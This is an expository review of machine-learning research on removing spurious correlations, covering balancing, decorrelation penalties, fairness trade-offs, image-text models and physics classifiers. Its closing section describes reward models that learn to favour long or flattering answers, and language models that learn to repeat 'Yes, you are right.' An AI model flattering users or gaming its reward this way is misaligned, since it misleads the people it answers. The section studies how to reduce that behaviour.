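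Schrouff and colleagues give conditions under which balancing works. They use the division of the input from the section on counterfactuals, where X_A^⊥ is the part that the attribute does not affect, and R stands for everything else. In the original data, it is enough that

X_A^⊥ ⟂ A | Y and R ⟂ (Y, X_A^⊥) | A.

For the birds, this means that birds of the same kind have bills that look the same on both backgrounds, and that the scenery gives no information about the bird beyond the background label. The classifier with the lowest loss on the balanced data then has the same average loss however often each bird appears on each background, and no classifier has a lower worst-case loss.

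Anti-causal tasks with a purely spurious association meet both conditions. In one test, the researchers added red or blue noise to images of handwritten digits so that the colour predicted whether the digit was small or large. A network trained on these images had a worst-group accuracy of 38.0% on data without this association, compared with 83.6% after balancing.

Causal tasks usually violate the first condition. Suppose that half of all reviews are informative and, independently, half are positive, where positivity stands in for upbeat customers. Readers vote a review helpful with probability 0.9 if it is both informative and positive, 0.5 if it is only one, and 0.1 if it is neither. Balancing votes and sentiment removes the association between them but creates one between sentiment and informativeness. Informative reviews now make up about 40% of the positive reviews and 60% of the negative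 ones, compared with 50% of each before.

For this reason, Schrouff and colleagues warn that balancing the data is not the same as deleting an arrow from the causal graph. A marginal penalty suits the original reviews, but on the balanced ones it would discourage the model from using informativeness. In their experiment with Amazon reviews, a moderate marginal penalty made the model less stable across distributions when they had balanced the data first.

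They also report that, when each model was tested on data like its own training data, the balanced model was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 65.8% for a model trained on data with only the labels balanced. This overstates how much accuracy balancing loses, because the second model could still exploit the shortcut. On data without the shortcut, the balanced model did slightly better, with 58.3% accuracy compared with 55.8%. The derivation is better evidence than the experiment that balancing can lose useful information.

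A second attribute can violate the other condition. In the earlier example of cameras that print the date, balancing bird and background doesn't stop the date from predicting the bird. The researchers added a second attribute to the digits, a green cross whose position also correlated with the label. After they balanced the data on colour alone, accuracy on data without these associations was 64.7% on average and 55.5% in the worst group.

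Balancing can also fail when label and attribute jointly affect a feature, as species and background jointly affect whether webbed feet are visible. In another digit experiment, the noise had one colour if the digit was large, the attribute was 1, or both, and a second colour otherwise. The colour predicts the label even when label and attribute are independent, because two of the three combinations that produce the first colour have a large digit, and the second colour appears only with small digits. The trained network's worst-group accuracy was 0% on data where the colour no longer depended on the digit.

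*Mind the Graph* maps this case to an earlier paper, *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021). That paper's guarantee of the best worst-case performance requires Y ⟂ A in the balanced data and also Y ⟂ A | X, which means that the attribute adds nothing about the label once the input is known. The coloured noise breaks the second condition, because someone who sees an unclear digit in the first colour and learns that the attribute is 0 can conclude that the digit is large.

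### Attributes that nobody has labelled

Most of the methods described so far require someone to name the attribute, and many also need its value for every training example. A method that has neither needs a substitute for human judgement about what is spurious.

*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an older approach, which assumes that networks learn unwanted attributes faster than relevant ones. Engineers train a deliberately biased auxiliary network, treat the examples on which it has a high loss as exceptions to the spurious pattern, and give them more weight. If the auxiliary network behaves like the background classifier, its errors are exactly the 100 minority images, and weighting these nine times as heavily as the others reproduces the balanced table. But a deliberately biased network also makes errors on mislabelled images and on birds hidden by fog, and giving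 those more weight would not make a classifier rely less on the background.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look inside a trained network for the cause of its errors. They express its activations as non-negative weighted sums of about ten patterns, or concepts. For each misclassified image in a held-out set, they compute a small change in the activations that would reduce the loss. When the network has mistaken a waterbird on land for a landbird, this change tends to add the "sea" concept, and when it has mistaken a landbird on water for a waterbird, the change tends to remove it. They count a concept as spurious if it shows both tendencies strongly.

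On Waterbirds, suppressing these concepts raised worst-group accuracy by as much as 17.9 percentage points without retraining. On CelebA, the largest gain was 10.4 points, although the concepts corresponded only loosely to the labelled attribute, gender. The method assumes that the relevant evidence is present when the network misses a member of a class and absent when it wrongly assigns an image to that class. A waterbird with its bill hidden violates this assumption, because the correction might add the bill. The held-out set must also contain exceptions to the spurious pattern, or there may be no informative errors.

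Mertia and colleagues use similarity between images instead of errors. In UrbanCars, 18.1% of all pairs of images from different classes shared a background or nearby object, but 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs did. They learn a linear map that pushes similar images of different classes apart while keeping images of the same class together. This assumes that whatever makes images of different classes look alike is spurious, which is plausible for cars in front of the same building, but two species of gull may look alike because the birds are similar.

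In *BiasEdit*, a vision-language model lists keywords for each image, and a program discards the class name and any keyword that doesn't make the class more likely. It treats the remaining keyword with the highest mutual information with the class as the unwanted attribute. An image-editing model then changes that attribute, for example by turning a picture of a young woman into one of a young man. Because these edits create the missing combinations of class and attribute, Seo and colleagues can apply the method even when every training image follows the spurious pattern.

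The method assumes that the most informative keyword, apart from the class name, is spurious. This resembles the earlier definitions that use only the data and has the same flaw. "Webbed feet" may well be more informative about the species than "water", in which case the editing model would produce waterbirds without webbed feet.

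## Does decorrelation produce the independence it aims for, and at what cost?

Researchers usually judge a decorrelation method by its accuracy on test data in which the attribute no longer predicts the label. But a classifier can be accurate on such data while its predictions still depend on the attribute, and a method that removes this dependence may also remove useful information. A fair assessment therefore needs to measure the remaining dependence and the errors in each group as well as the accuracy.

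### Accuracy on six biased datasets

Kavak and colleagues compared their two estimators of conditional distance correlation with seven other methods on six datasets.

| Dataset | Label | Unwanted attribute | Source of the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Vertical position | Horizontal position | Confounding |
| Blobs | Brightness of one blob | Brightness of another | The label affects the attribute |
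| Face pose | Direction of the face | Direction of the light | Selection |
| Face sex | Sex | Skin tone | Selection |
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | The label affects the attribute |
| MNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | Present in the original data |

Like the 1,000-image example, their version of Waterbirds has equal numbers of each kind of bird, with 90% of them on the matching background. On the first five datasets, they trained every method on biased data and tested it on data without the bias. They also added noise to the labels to make networks more likely to use the shortcut. For MNLI, an unbiased test set would have meant discarding too many examples, so they measured worst-group accuracy instead.

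The table gives R² for shapes and blobs, balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) for the next three datasets, and worst-group accuracy for MNLI. Group DRO requires discrete groups, so it doesn't apply to the first three datasets.

| Method | Shapes | Blobs | Face pose | Face sex | Waterbirds | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, biased data | 0.417 | 0.281 | 0.607 | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.616 |
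| DISCO_m | 0.688 | 0.759 | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.751 |
| sDISCO | 0.687 | 0.751 | 0.770 | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.760 |
| CIRCE | 0.606 | 0.748 | 0.681 | 0.822 | 0.894 | 0.516 |
| HSCIC | 0.568 | 0.470 | 0.708 | 0.748 | 0.853 | 0.716 |
| Adversarial training | 0.467 | 0.647 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.845 | 0.356 |
| Group DRO | – | – | – | 0.840 | 0.865 | 0.755 |
| Ordinary training, unbiased data | 0.757 | 0.889 | 0.976 | 0.904 | 0.908 | – |

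The best penalty recovered about 92% of the accuracy lost to the bias on Waterbirds, but only a little over half on face pose. So decorrelation can help a great deal, but unbiased training data always helped more in these experiments.

DISCO_m, sDISCO, CIRCE and HSCIC are all penalties meant to enforce the same condition, f(X) ⟂ A | Y, yet their results differ widely. CIRCE was the best method on Waterbirds but did worse than ordinary training on MNLI. Kavak and colleagues suggest that CIRCE did well on Waterbirds because they tried more settings for it than for their own methods, though the extra settings didn't prevent its poor result on MNLI. Either way, an engineer can't use the theory behind the condition to predict which penalty will work on a particular dataset.

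Adversarial training did even worse on MNLI. One possible reason is that the adversary in this comparison didn't receive the label, so it pushed the network towards marginal independence. In experiments by Veitch and colleagues, a marginal penalty also brought no improvement on MNLI.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. When Kavak and colleagues corrected an error in their code for sDISCO, its score rose on four datasets and fell on two. For example, it rose from 0.694 to 0.770 on face pose and fell from 0.788 to 0.751 on blobs. These changes are larger than many of the differences between methods.

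### How much dependence remains?

Because the shapes can be redrawn anywhere, Kavak and colleagues could also measure dependence directly. They moved each shape horizontally and recorded how much the network's prediction of its vertical position changed. They then moved the shapes vertically and checked how well the predictions followed.

| Method | Average change after a horizontal move | R² after vertical moves |
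|---|---|---|
| sDISCO | 0.058 | 0.718 |
| HSCIC | 0.064 | 0.602 |
| CIRCE | 0.064 | 0.594 |
| Adversarial training | 0.084 | 0.481 |

The true vertical position has a standard deviation of 0.2, so even with the best method, an irrelevant move changed the prediction by more than a quarter of that on average. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary network, so we can't tell how much dependence the penalties removed. The first three methods left similar amounts of dependence, so sDISCO is more accurate than the other two mainly because it keeps more information about the vertical position.

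These tests concern an attribute that the penalty included. In the related experiment described earlier, the penalty omitted one of two unwanted attributes, and the network remained somewhat sensitive to both.

For real data, researchers can instead train new classifiers, called probes, to recover the attribute from a network's internal representation. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, with 1,800 training runs on five tabular datasets and 60 on chest X-rays. Their main method, fair normalizing flows, estimates the distribution of each group's data and learns a representation in which the distributions match, either overall or within each label. After training, they fitted several kinds of probe to held-out data and reported the most successful one.

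They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe recovered the patient's sex from the representations of ordinary X-ray networks with an AUROC of 0.98. Training for marginal independence lowered this only to between 0.62 and 0.64. On the tabular data, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.58. No method removed the information completely, which agrees with Elazar and Goldberg's findings for tweets.

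Enforcing marginal independence can also leave the attribute easy to recover within a class. On the Adult census data, it reduced the overall AUROC of probes predicting the attribute from 0.93 to 0.58, but the probes still reached 0.85 among people with the same income label.

### Results for marginal and conditional independence

Parikh and colleagues then compared how the two kinds of independence affect predictions. In their main comparison, they made the groups' base rates more unequal by removing half of the positive examples from the lower-rate group in the tabular data, or from the women in the X-ray data. Each cell below gives the results for ordinary training, marginal independence and conditional independence, in that order. The parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of positive predictions, and the error-rate gap measures how far the predictions violate equalized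 odds.

| Dataset | AUROC for the label | Parity gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
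| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

Enforcing marginal independence nearly closed the parity gap on every dataset. On the tabular data, it lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19. It also widened the error-rate gap on four of the five datasets, to about six times its original size on the Dutch census data. This supports the paper's warning that removing demographic information can create a new bias.

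On COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, however, marginal independence also narrowed the error-rate gap. The criteria are known to conflict when base rates differ, so no useful classifier can close both gaps, but both can shrink if the ordinary classifier starts with large ones. On the X-rays, ordinary networks contained far more information about sex than the diagnosis required, and removing most of it lowered AUROC by only 0.01.

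Conditional independence narrowed the error-rate gap on six of the seven tasks, while lowering AUROC by at most 0.03. On the seventh, Communities & Crime, the gap rose from 0.20 to 0.28. Parikh and colleagues point out that one of the subsets there has fewer than 80 rows, so neither the training nor the measurement is reliable. Matching distributions within each class requires enough examples in every group.

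Enforcing conditional independence can also make predictive value less equal between groups, as the earlier conflicts between fairness criteria would suggest. On Adult, the gap between groups in the share of positive predictions that were correct rose from 0.18 to 0.40.

The researchers also trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data where the rates differed sharply. With marginal independence, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With conditional independence, the error-rate gap stayed small, at 0.05 before the change and 0.03 after. This matches Asiaee and Aryan's theorem about changes in base rates.

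### A lower bound on errors

The loss of accuracy under demographic parity has a floor that no better algorithm can lower. Suppose a classifier gives a positive prediction to the same share q of two groups, whose base rates are p₀ and p₁. If q is larger than a group's base rate, the excess predictions must be false positives. If q is smaller, the shortfall must be false negatives. The groups' error rates, e₀ and e₁, therefore satisfy

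e₀ ≥ |q − p₀| and e₁ ≥ |q − p₁|.

Adding the two inequalities gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |q − p₀| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

In the bird data, the base rates are 0.9 and 0.1, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8. The backgrounds are equally common, so the average error rate is at least 0.4 and accuracy can't exceed 60%. This is the limit of 600 correct images found earlier.

The bound doesn't determine how errors are divided between the backgrounds. A classifier with 60% overall accuracy can be wrong on 40% of the images with each background when q = 0.5, or right on every water image and wrong on 80% of the land images when q = 0.9.

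When one group is small, average accuracy can stay high even if the classifier gets most of that group wrong. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 images showed land, with the same base rates. A classifier could then satisfy demographic parity with 92% accuracy by getting all 900 water images right and 80 of the 100 land images wrong.

A partial reduction of the parity gap costs less. If the groups' shares of positive predictions may differ by Δ, the same argument gives

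e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − Δ.

For the birds, allowing a gap of 0.4 raises the limit on accuracy from 60% to 80%. Parikh and colleagues checked this version of the bound on 2,040 evaluations and found that none violated it. Since the bound is a theorem, this mainly confirms that their calculations were correct. Conditional independence doesn't limit accuracy in this way, because a perfect classifier satisfies it whatever the base rates are.

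### Levelling down and lost differences

A method can close a gap between groups by doing worse for the group that was better off, even when no theorem requires it. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this *levelling down*, which includes cases where every group ends up worse off. Suppose a test finds 90% of the sick patients in one group and 70% in another. If the hospital randomly discards some of the first group's positive results until it finds 70% there too, the gap disappears, but 20 more of every 100 sick patients in that group go untreated and nobody in the second group benefits.

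A penalty on the gap between groups falls by the same amount whether the model finds more of the sick patients in the worse-served group or misses more in the better-served one, which is called levelling down. According to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, the field doesn't do the measurement or analysis needed to justify levelling down in practice. The paper proposes focusing on harms instead of on equality alone. Parikh and colleagues also warn about levelling down under conditional independence, but detecting it requires comparing each group's results before and after training, because overall AUROC and gaps between groups can't show whether it happened.

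Enforcing conditional independence can also hide real differences among people with the same label. Suppose 80% of the sick patients in one group have severe disease, compared with 20% in another. A useful score might be 0.9 for severe cases and 0.6 for mild ones. This score has different distributions among the sick patients in the two groups, so it violates conditional independence.

One way to remove the violation is to give half of the sick patients in each group a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.6. In the first group, 30 of every 80 severe cases would then get the score for a mild case. In the second group, 30 of every 80 mild cases would get the score for a severe one. A score would no longer mean the same thing in both groups, which matters if doctors use it to decide whom to treat first.

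If the hospital only needs to know who is sick, it can leave the scores unchanged, because a threshold of 0.5 already identifies all the sick patients in both groups. Parikh and colleagues note that independence of the representation is sufficient but not necessary for equal error rates. An engineer who needs equal error rates at one threshold can therefore impose a weaker condition.

### When removing a feature lowers accuracy

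Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a spurious feature can increase errors when training data are limited, even if the remaining features fully determine the label.

In their simplest example, a label y depends on two relevant features, and a spurious feature s also depends on them:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂.

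The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many linear models fit it exactly. Khani and Liang assume that training selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does in some settings.

Without s, that model predicts 2z₁ and ignores z₂, because the training example contains no information about it. With s, the model can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and a weight of 1 on s, which reduces the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

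z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂.

The correct weight on z₂ is 2. If α is close to 2, using the spurious feature happens to give z₂ nearly the right weight, so removing it increases the error. If α is negative or greater than 4, removing it reduces the error. With more unseen features, removing the spurious feature can help a group in which one unseen feature varies and harm a group in which another varies. Khani and Liang prove that balancing the data to make s and y independent doesn't determine whether removal will help or harm.

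Researchers tested the idea by training networks on 1,000 celebrity photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One version of the network also received a label indicating whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with the earrings label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
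| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the label lowered average accuracy by one point but raised worst-group accuracy by nearly 26 points, so whether the removal was harmful depends on which measure matters. The test data contained the same association between earrings and lipstick as the training data, which favours a model that uses that association.

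The earrings were still visible in the photographs given to these networks, so the experiment tests deleting an input more than it tests decorrelation. It is still relevant because it shows that a small change in average accuracy can hide large changes in opposite directions. In a second experiment, the researchers hid words for social groups from a classifier of toxic comments. Its accuracy on harmless comments that contained "gay" rose by 19 points, while its accuracy on toxic ones fell by 40.

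More training data reduced the difference between the two versions in an experiment with handwritten digits, as the theory predicts. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the model with the spurious feature to label 50,000 more photographs, then used those labels to train a model without that feature. Its average accuracy was 83.2%, almost as high as with the earrings label, and its accuracy on people with earrings only was 58.7%.

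### When the attribute is a proxy

Particle physicists use decorrelation for a different purpose, to make classifiers less sensitive to the choice of simulation program. They train classifiers on imperfect simulations of collisions, so they need to estimate how wrong the results might be. Some processes can't be calculated exactly, so physicists compare the results from two simulation programs, such as Pythia and Herwig, and treat the difference as the uncertainty. If decorrelation makes a classifier's output the same for both programs, the classifier will seem to have no uncertainty from this source.

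Ghosh and Nachman (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, tested this reasoning on a classifier that separates sprays of particles produced by W bosons from those produced by ordinary quarks and gluons. They used adversarial training to make its output independent of which simulation program, Pythia or Herwig, had generated an event. With the classifier set to keep 10% of the W bosons, the relative difference in background rejection between the two programs fell from about 40% to about 20%.

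They then applied both classifiers to events from a third program, Sherpa, which they had not used in training. The difference between Sherpa and Pythia was nearly the same for the decorrelated classifier as for the ordinary one. A physicist with only the first two programs would have concluded that the uncertainty had halved, even though the classifier was about as sensitive to the choice of simulation as before. The decorrelated classifier was also worse at its task.

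A second experiment used a numerical setting that physicists vary to estimate the error in an approximate calculation. Adversarial training at least halved the classifier's sensitivity to this setting, but the difference between the approximate calculation and a more precise one stayed about the same or grew.

In both cases, the method made the classifier more independent of the attribute, but the attribute was only a stand-in for what the researchers wanted to know. Ghosh and Nachman advise against decorrelating from such stand-ins until physicists can list all the sources of the uncertainty. The same problem could arise if a hospital made a classifier give the same results on two scanners and took this as evidence that it would work on a third.

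### Image-text models

Incomplete attribute lists are also a problem in newer work on image-text models such as CLIP. Mertia and colleagues used UrbanCars, the benchmark with two unwanted attributes, to compare PRISM with other methods that change CLIP's vectors. They classified the images either by comparing them with text descriptions or by training a linear classifier on the changed vectors. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

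| Method | Text descriptions | Trained linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 0.0 | 38.7 |
| RoboShot | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| FairerCLIP | 58.1 | 8.1 |
| PRISM | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| PRISM-mini | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| Mertia and colleagues | 81.2 | 81.2 |

FairerCLIP penalises dependence between the vectors and a named attribute, while RoboShot, like PRISM, removes directions that a language model suggests. With a trained classifier, all four earlier methods did much worse than no debiasing. They also lowered average accuracy, so they didn't simply trade it for fairness. With text descriptions instead, FairerCLIP helped greatly. A method's success can therefore depend on how the representation is used afterwards.

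The earlier methods did better on some datasets with a single unwanted attribute. On the most biased version of BFFHQ, a set of faces in which a demographic attribute predicts age, PRISM raised a trained classifier's worst-group accuracy from 78.0% to 83.2%. On Waterbirds, PRISM lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 64.8%. Mertia and colleagues' method improved on unchanged CLIP in both cases.

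Khani and Liang's theory gives one reason several attributes are harder to handle than one. In their linear model, two spurious features can share a weight that would otherwise fall on one of them, so removing one can increase the model's reliance on the other. Mertia and colleagues suspect something similar happens on UrbanCars.

Larger models might solve the problem without decorrelation. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) used text descriptions to classify images with 194 public image-text models of 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They calculated rank correlations between the models' properties and their performance on three benchmarks.

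| Property | Average accuracy, ImageNet | Worst group, CelebA (one attribute) | Worst group, UrbanCars (two attributes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at recognising objects in general, but size was almost unrelated to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The models differed in many other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger ones were on average 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet and 4.2 points less accurate in the worst group on UrbanCars. The 4.2-point difference is weak evidence that size does harm, because the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13.

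The amount and quality of training data mattered more consistently. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset of about two billion images averaged 78.7% accuracy in the worst group on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on a similar amount of unfiltered web data. These averages cover different kinds of models, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

### Reward models that prefer long or flattering answers

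A reward model learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. If the answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Developers then train a language model to produce answers with high rewards. If people in the training data tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model may rely on length, and the language model may learn to be verbose. Length and flattery are attributes in the same sense as the background in a photo of a bird.

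In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty to reward model training. To reduce length bias, they sorted answers into bins by length and penalised differences between the reward distributions of each pair of bins. A conditional version did this separately for preferred and rejected answers.

The flattery experiment used questions in which the user proposes an answer but is unsure about it. The phrase "Yes, you are right." was added to the preferred answer with 80% probability and to the rejected one with 20% probability. After training on the resulting rewards, the language model generated 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of the questions. The marginal penalty lowered this to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty to 19.8%.

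Wang and colleagues derive the marginal condition from a causal graph in which the answer and its length affect the preference. In the flattery data, however, they chose where to put the phrase based on which answer was preferred, so the label affected the attribute. Under Veitch and colleagues' path rules, an invariant reward model would then satisfy conditional independence. This is consistent with the conditional penalty's better result.

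The experiment is a narrow test of flattery because the user's proposed answer was always correct, so agreeing with it was accurate. The results show that a penalty can discourage a stock phrase, but not whether the language model would contradict a user who was wrong. The measure is also lenient, because a question no longer counts if even one of the 50 answers lacks the phrase.

Other experiments used sentiment classification, with data in which all the positive reviews mentioned a particular topic. On restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty reduced reliance on the topic and raised accuracy to at least 97%. On film reviews, it also reduced reliance, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic fell from about 74% to 58%. The marginal penalty raised that accuracy to 88% but reduced reliance less. A model that guesses at random also has no topic bias, so the conditional penalty's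 low bias on film reviews may partly reflect its poor accuracy.

For length, the researchers trained language models with many settings and compared their answers with the starting model's. Both penalties generally gave better results than an ordinary reward model with an explicit length deduction. Stronger penalties also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher, which is desirable only up to a point, since a longer answer may include a necessary step.

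*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead separates the reward model's representation into a part that should affect the reward and a part that should not. On mathematical problems, the model's rewards varied less with length than those of the comparison methods. The paper measures this by grouping answers by length and calculating how much the average reward differs between groups. Because this measure is marginal, even a reward model that judged only correctness would appear biased towards length if correct solutions tend to be longer than incorrect ones.
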